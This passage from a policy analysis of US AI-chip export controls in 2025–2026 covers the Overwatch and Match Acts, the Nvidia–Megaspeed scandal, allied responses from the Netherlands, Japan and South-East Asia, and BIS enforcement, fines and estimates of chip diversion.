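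Mast modelled the procedure on the review of foreign arms sales. Congress appears never to have stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution. In 1986 it passed one against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, but Reagan vetoed it and the Senate fell one vote short of an override. In 2019 it passed three against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate did not override any.

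The review can still influence a sale. Reagan dropped Stinger missiles from the Saudi package in 1986 to win votes, and 30 days' notice of a chip licence would give opponents time to publicise the buyer's name. BIS had approved H200 sales to Chinese companies by May 2026, but according to Lau and colleagues, a *New York Times* investigation of the approved buyers did not appear until 7 November. Mast published the licence records 12 days later.

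The ban on the most powerful chips is much stronger than the review procedure while it lasts, because it stays in force without any action by Congress. A president who wanted to sell Blackwells would need a new law, whereas a sale under the review procedure goes ahead unless Congress can override a veto. The notice requirement for computer exports in the 1990s had a similar weakness and did little to slow the rise in the limits.

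### The scandal and the election

American authorities suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, of helping China obtain restricted chips.

Beijing denies that Alice Huang is a spy, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he had never had any indication that she was linked to Chinese intelligence and did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. But he also said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman and Feldman's (2026) *Jensen Huang hearing*. A year earlier, he had said that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

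The scandal damaged Jensen Huang, on whom Nvidia's influence most depended. Mast accused him of "willful blindness". In KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, speaks of a "serious blow to the company's credibility". House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus for limiting chip exports, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said new limits were very likely. On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List.

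However, the majority for stricter controls predated the scandal. The House committee had voted for the Overwatch Act nine months before the story appeared, and the act had been in the Senate's defence bill since July. Nvidia's main loss was its ability to get the provisions taken out again.

It is hard to say how much the scandal contributed to the December agreement, because the congressional elections came five days after the *New York Times* report and added to the pressure for chip restrictions. Democrats won both chambers, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said that he strongly supported the Senate's chip provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Republican leaders could therefore expect Democrats to write their own restrictions in 2027. As The Business Times argues, this gave Republicans an incentive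 to pass a version they could accept while they still controlled Congress.

### Nvidia gives some ground

On 30 November, the day before Huang first testified to the House, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that checks the identity and location of their chips. It also said it supported a law to give Commerce clear authority over remote access, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. Four months earlier, it had warned that such a law could hurt its business. The Standard, in a Reuters report, called Nvidia's new openness to export limits "a notable shift".

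Part of this was easy for Nvidia to concede because BIS had already restricted remote access, so a law would mostly confirm rules the company already had to follow. Nvidia's tracking software, introduced in 2025, also undermines the earlier claim that tracking might not be feasible. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply.

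Nvidia may have concluded that stricter rules were coming and that it would do better to help write them. Huang told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". Yet two days earlier he had repeated his argument to House members that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market. The company has changed its position more on enforcement than on sales.

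### Voters

Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Their article doesn't give the question's wording or the sample size, and the result is only indirectly relevant to export controls. Voters could have given that answer because they worried about a data centre's electricity use, feared losing a job or wanted to beat China, without having any opinion about H200 chips.

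Warren told the hearing that she had not met a single American who thought the Chinese military should be allowed to use American AI against the United States. Probably few people would disagree, and Nvidia's supporters wouldn't either. They argue that selling older chips keeps China dependent on American technology. To get a useful result, pollsters would have to present voters with that trade-off and ask how much they cared about it compared with other issues. Even a large majority for strict controls would have little effect on Congress if hardly anyone voted on the issue.

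Public opinion probably matters more through what politicians expect voters to think later than through what voters think now. A member of Congress who helped chip sales to China in 2025 ran little political risk, because few voters knew about the sales. After a month of headlines about a suspected spy, an opponent could easily use the same position in an advertisement.

### The defence bill in December

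The House version of the defence bill contained nothing comparable to the Senate's chip provisions, so House negotiators had to agree to them. Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and he gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Eastland reports that the Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts remained in the bill with minimal changes. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

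Congress has passed a defence act in each of the last fifty years, so the provisions had a good chance of becoming law. As with the satellite provision of 1998, a president who objected would have to veto the whole defence bill to stop them. Members would also be voting on soldiers' pay, so a large majority for the final bill would be very weak evidence of support for chip controls.

Nvidia asked for much the same thing in 2025 and 2026. It won in 2025 but was losing by December 2026, despite spending a record amount in the third quarter of that year, so money alone can't explain the difference. The scandal and the election are the obvious explanations, but the administration's attitude had also changed. The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025. In 2026 it did not endorse the Overwatch Act, but it supplied the language on remote access.

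The final text also constrained Trump less than its supporters' speeches suggested. He had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so an 18-month ban on selling them would match his stated position. Under the Overwatch Act as Mast introduced it, BIS could keep approving H200 sales to China unless Congress overrode a veto.

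## What keeps allied and partner governments enforcing the controls

The Match Act is aimed mainly at allies, unlike the other chip bills that congressional negotiators put into the defence bill in December 2026. It would give countries that produce chip-making machines a few months to match American restrictions on China. If they refused, Washington would impose the restrictions on their companies. The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since the spring, although it has restricted sales of such machines since 2023, largely under American pressure.

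The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, memory or chips that China can't easily replace. Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates host data centres that use American chips. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) compares what the supplier countries' laws allow. The table combines its findings with later reporting.

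| | What it supplies | Legal powers | Business at stake | American pressure | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | Licences for listed machines; no list of restricted buyers | About 20% of ASML's 2026 revenue | Talks, rules on American parts, Match Act | Required licences from 2023, added two models in 2024, opposes the Match Act |
| Japan | Machines from Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon | Licences for listed machines; buyer list limited to weapons and military uses | A larger share of revenue for Tokyo Electron than for ASML | Talks, Match Act | Required licences for 23 types of machine from 2023, resisted limits on servicing |
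| South Korea | Memory chips, some machines | Some limits on buyers; a law protecting industrial technology | Samsung and SK Hynix factories in China | Foreign direct product rule | Blocked some technology transfers to China |
| Taiwan | TSMC's chips | Some limits on buyers; limits on helping Chinese chip makers | Orders from Chinese chip designers | Foreign direct product rule | Restricted its citizens and companies |
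| Malaysia | Data centres | Approval of data-centre projects | Nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021 | November 2026 licence rule | Told operators to comply |
| Singapore | Data centres, chip trading | Action against false declarations | 22% of Nvidia's revenue, on paper | November 2026 licence rule | Offered to help with American checks |

Seven conditions might explain why governments cooperate or refuse: a shared view of the threat, adequate legal authority, equal sacrifice by American firms, assurance that competitors won't take the lost sales, protection from Chinese retaliation, credible American penalties, and steady American policy.

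### The 2023 agreement on chip-making machines

Since 2019, the Dutch have kept ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, attributes this to American persuasion. By its account, the machine contained too little American technology for the United States to block the sale, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, American officials shared an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

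ASML could still sell its deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The most capable of these use immersion, which passes the light through a thin layer of water to print finer patterns. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to advanced Chinese chip factories. Early the next year it reportedly reached an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan for them to impose similar restrictions. The two governments announced their plans in March 2023. Japan's licence requirements took effect in July and the Dutch ones, which covered ASML's better DUV machines, in September.

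The agreement left large gaps. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, listed three of them for a Senate committee in February 2023, as Allen and Goldston recount:

- American citizens needed a licence to help an advanced Chinese chip factory, even with foreign equipment that no rule covered. Dutch and Japanese citizens did not.
- Neither ally restricted sales to named Chinese chip companies, as the Entity List does.
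- Neither had specific controls on supplying China's own makers of chip-making machines.

ASML's engineers could therefore keep servicing machines in factories that American engineers had to leave. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan also judged license applications without a presumption of denial.

The delay between the announcement and the rules gave Chinese companies time to stock up. Their imports of chip-making machines rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. Buying continued after the rules took effect, because the 2023 agreement left many DUV machines available and did little to limit how many China could buy. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. According to one estimate cited by Hindustan Times, Chinese factories now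 have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

### What allied law allows

In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan both imposed controls that go beyond the Wassenaar Arrangement without passing a new law. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from spring 2026, therefore goes too far in claiming that they cannot impose such controls. The Dutch used Article 9 of the European Union's export control regulation, which lets member states restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan used a 1949 foreign trade act. They had good reason not to wait for Wassenaar, because adding an item to its common list can take up to three years and requires the consent of every member, including Russia.

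Allied laws are much weaker on buyers and services. The EU has no equivalent of the Entity List, so its members must use sanctions to restrict a particular company. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict buyers, but by March 2025 none had publicly done so for Chinese AI and chip firms in the way the United States had. Allied export laws restrict services only when the services might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. BIS decided in 2022 that help with making advanced chips could count as such a contribution, but no ally has adopted this interpretation.

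No ally has anything like the foreign direct product rule either. Allen and Goldston give an example from 2019, when Japan required individual licences to export certain chip-making chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies legally avoided the requirement by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries. ASML couldn't move its factories nearly so easily, but a maker of parts or chemicals might be able to move its production.

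Legal authority affects how allies control exports more than whether they do, because a willing government can often use laws other than its export control law. South Korea has used a law on industrial secrets to stop companies transferring technology to China, even without a direct link to national security. Taiwan uses rules outside its export control system to stop its citizens and companies from supporting Chinese chip makers.

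### Exemptions for governments that adopt the controls

The United States can restrict exports of many foreign-made machines without an ally's consent. In October 2023 it began restricting two older ASML immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contained American parts. ASML then struggled to get licences from two governments, and Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. In September 2024 the Dutch government adopted its own licence requirement for both models, copied the relevant American wording and took over the licensing.

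Both governments benefited from this arrangement. The Dutch recovered the authority to license ASML's machines, and ASML could deal with one government instead of two. Washington got an ally to enforce the restriction under Dutch law. The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, presented the decision as a matter of national security, which would have been harder if Washington had publicly given her a deadline.

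In December 2024 the United States widened the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign chip-making machines that contain any American chip. Because the rule treats a chip made with American machines as American, in practice it covers almost any modern chip-making machine. It applied to South Korean sales of chip-making machines and high-bandwidth memory, though South Korea might be exempted if it adopted equivalent controls. A government in this position can't protect all its companies' sales by refusing to adopt controls, since the companies would then need licences from American officials instead of its own. It therefore has a reason to adopt the controls, provided it believes the United States will enforce the rule.

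### What the Match Act asks

The Match Act turns this bargain into a legal obligation with a deadline. Under the version that sponsors introduced in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), American officials would have to follow this timetable:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, they list the machines and Chinese factories that the controls should cover.
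2. By day 90, they report to Congress on negotiations with allies, including any incentives on offer.
3. By day 150, they either certify that every allied supplier has adopted the controls or name the ones that haven't.

Allies would have to stop sales of the listed machines anywhere in China. The list must include every immersion DUV machine, however old or slow. Allies would also have to refuse licences for supplying or servicing advanced Chinese factories, and "servicing" includes remote troubleshooting, software updates and training. Factories in China that foreign companies already own, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, are exempt.

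Under the act, if a country refused to adopt the restrictions, the United States would apply them to that country's exports, either directly or through the American parts in its machines. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply. They could lift the American restrictions for a country that adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had weakened its restrictions. The act would expire after five years.

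A later Senate version kept the 150 days and the possible extension but added conditions that officials must meet before restricting an ally's exports, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Amuse on X reports that another later version, which a House committee approved by 36 votes to 8 in April, allows 240 days. If the president signed the defence bill on 18 December, as he did in 2025, the deadline would fall on 17 May 2027 under the Senate version or 15 August 2027 under the House version. Either date would leave Chinese companies about as much time to stockpile machines as they had in 2023.

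Eastland reports that the negotiators replaced the bill's outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that ASML and other toolmakers get American permission. This concession is important because servicing may matter more than new sales in the short run. China's two big memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Without ASML's maintenance, however, Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months. The softened bill lets BIS decide whether to allow that maintenance, so a president who wanted to spare the factories could have the licences approved.

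### What the toolmakers could lose

ASML expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, with about 20% from China, according to *ASML Aktie*, an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de. In 2025 its revenue was €32.7 billion, and Zhang puts China's share at 29.1%. In money, that is

€32.7 billion × 0.291 ≈ €9.5 billion in 2025

€44.5 billion × 0.20 ≈ €8.9 billion in 2026

China's share fell by almost a third, but sales to China fell by only about 6%. Most of the change came from rapid growth elsewhere. (Other estimates of the 2025 share range from 27% to 33%.)

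ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14% to 15%. This probably includes machines that Chinese customers would stop buying if nobody could maintain them. Services bring in about a quarter of ASML's revenue worldwide, so if the proportion is similar in China, servicing there brings in only about 5% of the total:

0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

ASML might replace some of these sales by selling the machines to other customers, since it expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed its planned capacity. The bill may hurt Tokyo Electron more. Hindustan Times reports that Tokyo Electron and the American company Applied Materials both get a larger share of their revenue from China than ASML, whose share was 19% in the first nine months of 2026.

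The companies also worry that competitors would replace them in China. In lithography, an ally can be fairly sure that no other ally's companies will do so, because the main suppliers are Dutch and Japanese and the Match Act would bind both countries at once. A deal that the Dutch made alone would not offer the same assurance. Chinese competitors are harder to exclude. The broker Bernstein estimates that their share of chip-making machine sales in China has grown from less than 10% in 2021 to more than 25%, although CSIS says that domestic lithography machines meet only about 1% of China's needs.

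Dassen argues that further restrictions would make China develop its own machines faster. They probably would, but China was already trying to do this. In December 2025 it told chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, so ASML can expect to lose some Chinese business whether or not the Match Act passes.

There is also a security argument for letting ASML service its machines. Paul Triolo, a consultant whose firm advises chip companies, wrote in The Wire China in spring 2025 that the Dutch and Japanese governments want their companies' staff to keep access to the equipment because Chinese engineers might otherwise take it apart and copy it. Access also lets the toolmakers see what Chinese customers are doing. The argument favors companies that sell servicing contracts, but it isn't obviously wrong. One lithography veteran told Hindustan Times that a Chinese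 competitor could hire ASML's local staff and study the abandoned machines.

### The Dutch reply

The Dutch first objected to how the US was pursuing export controls. IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026) reported in May that the Dutch government wanted to keep control of its own export policy and judge licences case by case. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington. The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* quotes him as saying that protecting sensitive technology "must happen on a voluntary basis".

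By November the government was openly trying to defeat the bill. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that he aimed to stop it from passing. On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He planned to raise it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, standing beside him, called for European solidarity with member states under economic pressure. Germany also objected.

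Some of the opposition comes from a different view of the threat. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, which argues that Russia is Europe's main security problem and that Washington seems too accommodating towards it. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why the Netherlands should lose sales to help America against China when America does less to help Europe against Russia.

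But the Dutch do see some danger from China. They blocked exports of extreme ultraviolet machines, and in 2024 Klever said technical progress had made the older machines a greater security risk. Japan, which is much closer to China and presumably more worried about its military, also resisted limits on servicing. Sharing Washington's view of the threat seems to be enough for allies to accept some controls on the most advanced machines, but not a ban that costs a national champion much of its business.

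### Whether the H200 sales weakened the American case

After the H200 decision, the contradiction in asking ASML to sell less would have been obvious to Dutch officials. Complaints about it became prominent in November 2026. A second *ASML Aktie* (2026) article, citing the NL Times, reports that a Dutch minister criticised Washington for allowing very advanced AI chips into China while restricting its allies further. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said the same policy "doesn't make any sense".

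Nvidia's H200 sales probably made it harder for European politicians to defend new restrictions at home. A minister who asks voters to accept losses at ASML has to explain why Nvidia can get licences. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200, but ministers still face that question because BIS can still approve sales.

However, the H200 decision can't have started the disagreement, which is much older. The Dutch and Japanese resisted limits on servicing throughout the Biden administration and again in talks in Tokyo in February 2025, ten months before the decision. According to press reports, the objections the Dutch raised in May and June 2026 concerned sovereignty and ASML's business. The Dutch also did not abandon their existing controls after the H200 decision. In late November 2026 they still required licences for their better immersion machines, although theory predicts that an ally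 will start selling once the leading country relents.

The United States also has a reasonable answer to the charge of hypocrisy. Selling China older chips while restricting chip-making machines is consistent if the aim is to keep China dependent on American chips, because the machines would let China make its own for years.

American toolmakers are a closer comparison for ASML. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), from the Vandenberg Coalition, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that American toolmakers face restrictions that their Dutch and Japanese competitors do not. This is fair for servicing and named buyers. But Applied Materials still earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, so it is hard to argue that the American companies have given up the market.

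### Chinese retaliation

Beijing has repeatedly threatened governments that join the American controls. China's ambassador to the Netherlands said his country "won't just swallow this", and Triolo reports that Beijing has called limits on servicing a red line. In April 2026 China combined its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in new regulations on supply-chain security. A Dutch government that restricts ASML therefore has to consider what China might do to other Dutch companies.

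Allies and their trading partners can suffer for a US policy that Washington then suspends, as happened with Nexperia, a Dutch-based maker of simple chips. In September 2025 the United States issued a rule extending its restrictions on listed Chinese firms to companies they own at least half of. CSIS says American pressure connected with the rule was one reason the Dutch government took control of Nexperia from its Chinese owner. China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortages shut Honda plants in Mexico. Washington then suspended the rule for a year.

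Triolo writes that American officials were fairly sympathetic to allied fears of retaliation in 2024 but offered no concrete help, such as money for Japan to develop other sources of critical minerals. Such help would have been a side payment in the backfill game, and it might have been better than a public dispute with the Dutch. The Match Act requires officials to assess incentives for allies, but the version introduced in the House doesn't fund any.

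Chinese retaliation isn't certain. After holding talks, the Dutch minister quoted in *ASML Aktie* said he saw no sign that Beijing planned to punish the Netherlands over the Match Act, because it regarded the bill as America's doing. An ally might therefore suffer less if Washington visibly forced it to restrict sales than if it did so voluntarily, which would weaken the incentive to volunteer.

### Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

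South-East Asian governments responded much more mildly to the November 2026 licence rule than the Dutch did to the Match Act. Within days, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres should comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington had explained the requirements, and was investigating alleged re-exports of chips.

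Malaysia has promised to obey American rules, and The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that it also agreed to tell data centres not to host or serve companies that the United States had blacklisted. Malaysia had a lot to lose, because data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion, or about 35%, of the RM350.4 billion in investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could reduce economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027, but only in the worst case, where the rule disrupted data centres for six months and delayed a quarter of construction. Losing access to American chips altogether would presumably reduce growth much more.

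Singapore offered less help with enforcement. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government did not enforce other countries' export controls but would help American officials carry out checks, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance*. He also pointed out that most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Singapore can inspect its own data centres but has little control over chips its companies buy and ship directly elsewhere.

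The United States can also be slow to act even when a host government cooperates. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, and American officials inspected the company's chips there that June. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 2026, after the scandal.

In the United Arab Emirates, the United States relies more on choosing who receives the hardware, using the licence exemption for approved companies. This approach depends less on local law and gives those companies a reason to avoid any customer who might put their approved status at risk.

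Malaysia differs from the Netherlands mainly in having less to withhold from the United States. It needs American chips and has no product that American chip companies depend on to the same degree. BIS can punish Malaysia by refusing licences and can also reward it, because the agency considers a country's export controls and cooperation when it judges applications, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Netherlands also depends on American technology, but the American AI industry depends on ASML's machines, so penalties that disrupted ASML would hurt the chip factories that supply Nvidia.

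The 2024 transfer of licensing suggests that American penalties can still work against the Dutch, but that demand concerned two models and left the Dutch government in charge. The Match Act covers a much larger business and sets the terms in American law. The Dutch have asked the EU to examine how it could protect companies from the act. Their request recalls 1982, when European governments ordered companies to defy American sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline. ASML would find defiance difficult because its machines contain American parts. It would more likely comply while the Dutch government protested and became less willing to help with the next American request.

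### Whether allies can rely on Washington

Allied governments have watched the United States change its chip rules repeatedly since 2025, sometimes as part of a deal with China. CSIS reports that BIS has lost many staff, including people who negotiated earlier agreements, and has sharply reduced working-level contact with foreign governments. Triolo says the dismissal of two BIS experts in February 2025 stunned allies, including Japan.

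In June 2026, allies learned that American controls could also restrict their own access to AI. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning when Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models after a Commerce Department order. They recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access. An ally might reasonably ask for such a guarantee in return for restricting its own exports.

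The Match Act could make American policy on chipmaking machines more dependable. It would require Washington to keep restrictions on American toolmakers as well, so Applied Materials could not lobby to have them removed as easily as Nvidia got the H200 policy changed. Dutch and Japanese officials would know that their companies' American competitors faced the same limits for up to five years.

Amuse on X argues the opposite, that a president bargains better if he can decide what to demand, what to offer and when to stop. The Dutch concession of 2024 supports this, since the two governments reached it without a deadline from Congress. But the same freedom lets a president trade the controls away to Beijing after an ally has accepted losses to support them. To reassure allies, the law would have to bind the White House on American sales while leaving it free to negotiate how each ally restricts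 its own. The bill gives the White House some of this flexibility by testing whether an ally's rules have "the same practical effect" as American ones. The decision to let BIS license servicing gives it more, but also again allows Washington to relax a restriction it has just asked its allies to adopt.

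## Enforcement and diversion data

A licence requirement for AI chips or for servicing ASML's machines restricts trade only as far as officials enforce it. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the bureau was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever". The fines BIS has imposed support his claim. But it also went thirteen months without adding a company to the Entity List, and chips worth billions of dollars may have reached China without a licence.

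### Staff and money

BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, according to GAO, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. The administration then asked for $303 million for 2026, $112 million more than in 2025 (Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025)), which puts the 2025 budget at about $191 million. Congress provided $235 million, as Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports, or about two-fifths of the requested increase:

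(235 − 191) ÷ (303 − 191) ≈ 0.39

BIS has asked for $450 million for 2027, partly to hire 290 more enforcement agents. It now has fewer than 200, according to *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), the conservative site RedState's summary of reporting by The Atlantic and CBS News. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines each year (Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*). Fines are a slightly odd way to defend the budget, because an agency that deterred every violation would collect none.

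The Atlantic also reported that Commerce had moved some agents to Lutnick's personal security detail, usually three or four at a time. Commerce acknowledged the assignments and cited threats against him. The assignments took up about 2% of the agents, so they probably did less harm than losing up to 50 skilled employees, some of them chip experts, over 18 months. On 20 November 2026 the department's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

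Exporters do most of the checking of buyers, so they need to know what the rules require. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that Commerce is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. The 2027 budget request contains nothing for improving guidance or reducing the backlog of licence applications.

### Fines

Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler's testimony as summarised in Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. A few large cases account for much of the money. The table uses announcements from the BIS *News and Updates* page.

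| Company | Penalty announced | Unlicensed sales | Value of sales | BIS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | July 2025 | Chip-design tools, 2015 to 2020 | $45 million | $95 million |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | Chip-making machines, 2021 to 2022 | $126 million | $252 million |
| Bosch | June 2026 | Sensors and car software, 2020 to 2024 | $72 million | $36 million |

In the first six and a half months of fiscal year 2026, BIS imposed about $258 million in civil penalties, 98% of it on Applied Materials. None of the three cases concerned AI chips, and the sales in the Cadence case had ended two years before the first AI chip controls. The record fines are therefore good evidence that BIS will punish large Western companies, but not that it was stopping AI chips from reaching China.

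Whether fines deter depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose that a company earns a profit margin m on an illegal sale, that BIS catches it with probability q, and that the fine is f times the value of the sale. Ignoring prison and damage to the company's reputation, the fine deters when

q × f ≥ m

If a seller earns a 20% margin and the fine is twice the sale, as Applied Materials paid, BIS needs to catch one violation in ten to cancel the expected profit. If the fine is half the sale, as Bosch paid after reporting itself, BIS needs to catch four in ten. The Applied Materials fine was already the legal maximum, so BIS can increase deterrence beyond that level only by catching more violations.

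### Prosecutions

Smugglers face prison as well as fines. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments said that, since Trump returned to office, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations involving chips worth billions of dollars (dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*).

One case accounts for most of the publicly alleged value of diverted hardware. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with sending Nvidia chips to China. California Insider's *US Charges Supermicro Cofounder, 2 Workers With Sending Nvidia Chips to China* puts the value of the diverted servers at $2.5 billion or more. The Justice Department describes a conspiracy to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers, but the value that reached China may be lower.

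The other cases look much smaller. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, and authorities seized $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). The Justice Department alleges illegal exports over almost three years in a California case from August 2025, and over more than two years in a Florida case with four defendants. Prosecutions therefore reveal diversion late, and some diversion from 2026 may not become public until 2028 or 2029.

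### How many chips reached China

The prosecutions give a lower bound on smuggling, provided the allegations are true. They include only the shipments that investigators found and that prosecutors think they can prove, and Kessler says investigators have more leads than they can handle. They are also a poor guide to trends, because if Congress paid for 290 more agents, prosecutions would probably rise even if smuggling fell.

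Even the floor may be high. If servers cost about $40,000 for each chip inside them, which is only a rough assumption, $2.5 billion buys

2,500,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 62,500 chips

China received very few H200s under licence in the first half of 2026. If most of the servers in the Super Micro case reached China, that one alleged scheme supplied far more restricted chips than the whole H200 licensing programme had by then.

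Press reports also give figures of $2 billion to $12 billion for Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal. These figures measure what the company bought or agreed to buy, so they are an upper limit on what it could have diverted.

| Published figure | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion or more, Super Micro case | Indictment | Unproven, and may include servers that never reached China |
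| About $2 billion, Megaspeed | *New York Times* investigation | Shows purchases, not where the chips went |
| About $4.6 billion, Megaspeed | Bloomberg's review of trade records | Includes chips that Megaspeed rented out |
| $12 billion, Megaspeed | Press reports of deals with Nvidia | Some of the chips may never have been delivered |

The three Megaspeed figures come from Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* and Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). American authorities believe that Chinese companies have obtained hardware worth billions of dollars through smuggling as a whole, mostly via South-East Asia, according to a Bloomberg report that Infobae summarises in *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los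 socios de nube* (2026).

A model can try to count the diversion that nobody has caught, but it has to multiply several uncertain numbers. Suppose that a million chips go to countries where diversion is a risk, that between 5% and 30% of them are unaccounted for, and that between 20% and 80% of the missing chips end up in China. The answer then lies between

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 10,000

1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 240,000

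These inputs are invented, but they show that fairly ordinary uncertainty about two shares can produce a 24-fold range. Trade data can't narrow the range much, because a chip missing from one country's records may be legally in another. For example, companies buy many chips in Singapore for data centres elsewhere.

### What is known about Megaspeed

A Chinese gaming and cloud company set up Megaspeed as its Singapore unit in 2023. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. A scandal began in November 2026 with reports of a relationship between Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The two are not related by family. American officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence.

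To support its denials, Megaspeed said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites and found no evidence of illicit transfers (The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*). But the ministry said in November 2026 that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, "has never been cleared" (The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026)). Singapore suspects that servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had counted all of Megaspeed's units, but in November Nvidia would not say whether it had made the repeat visits it promised a year earlier.

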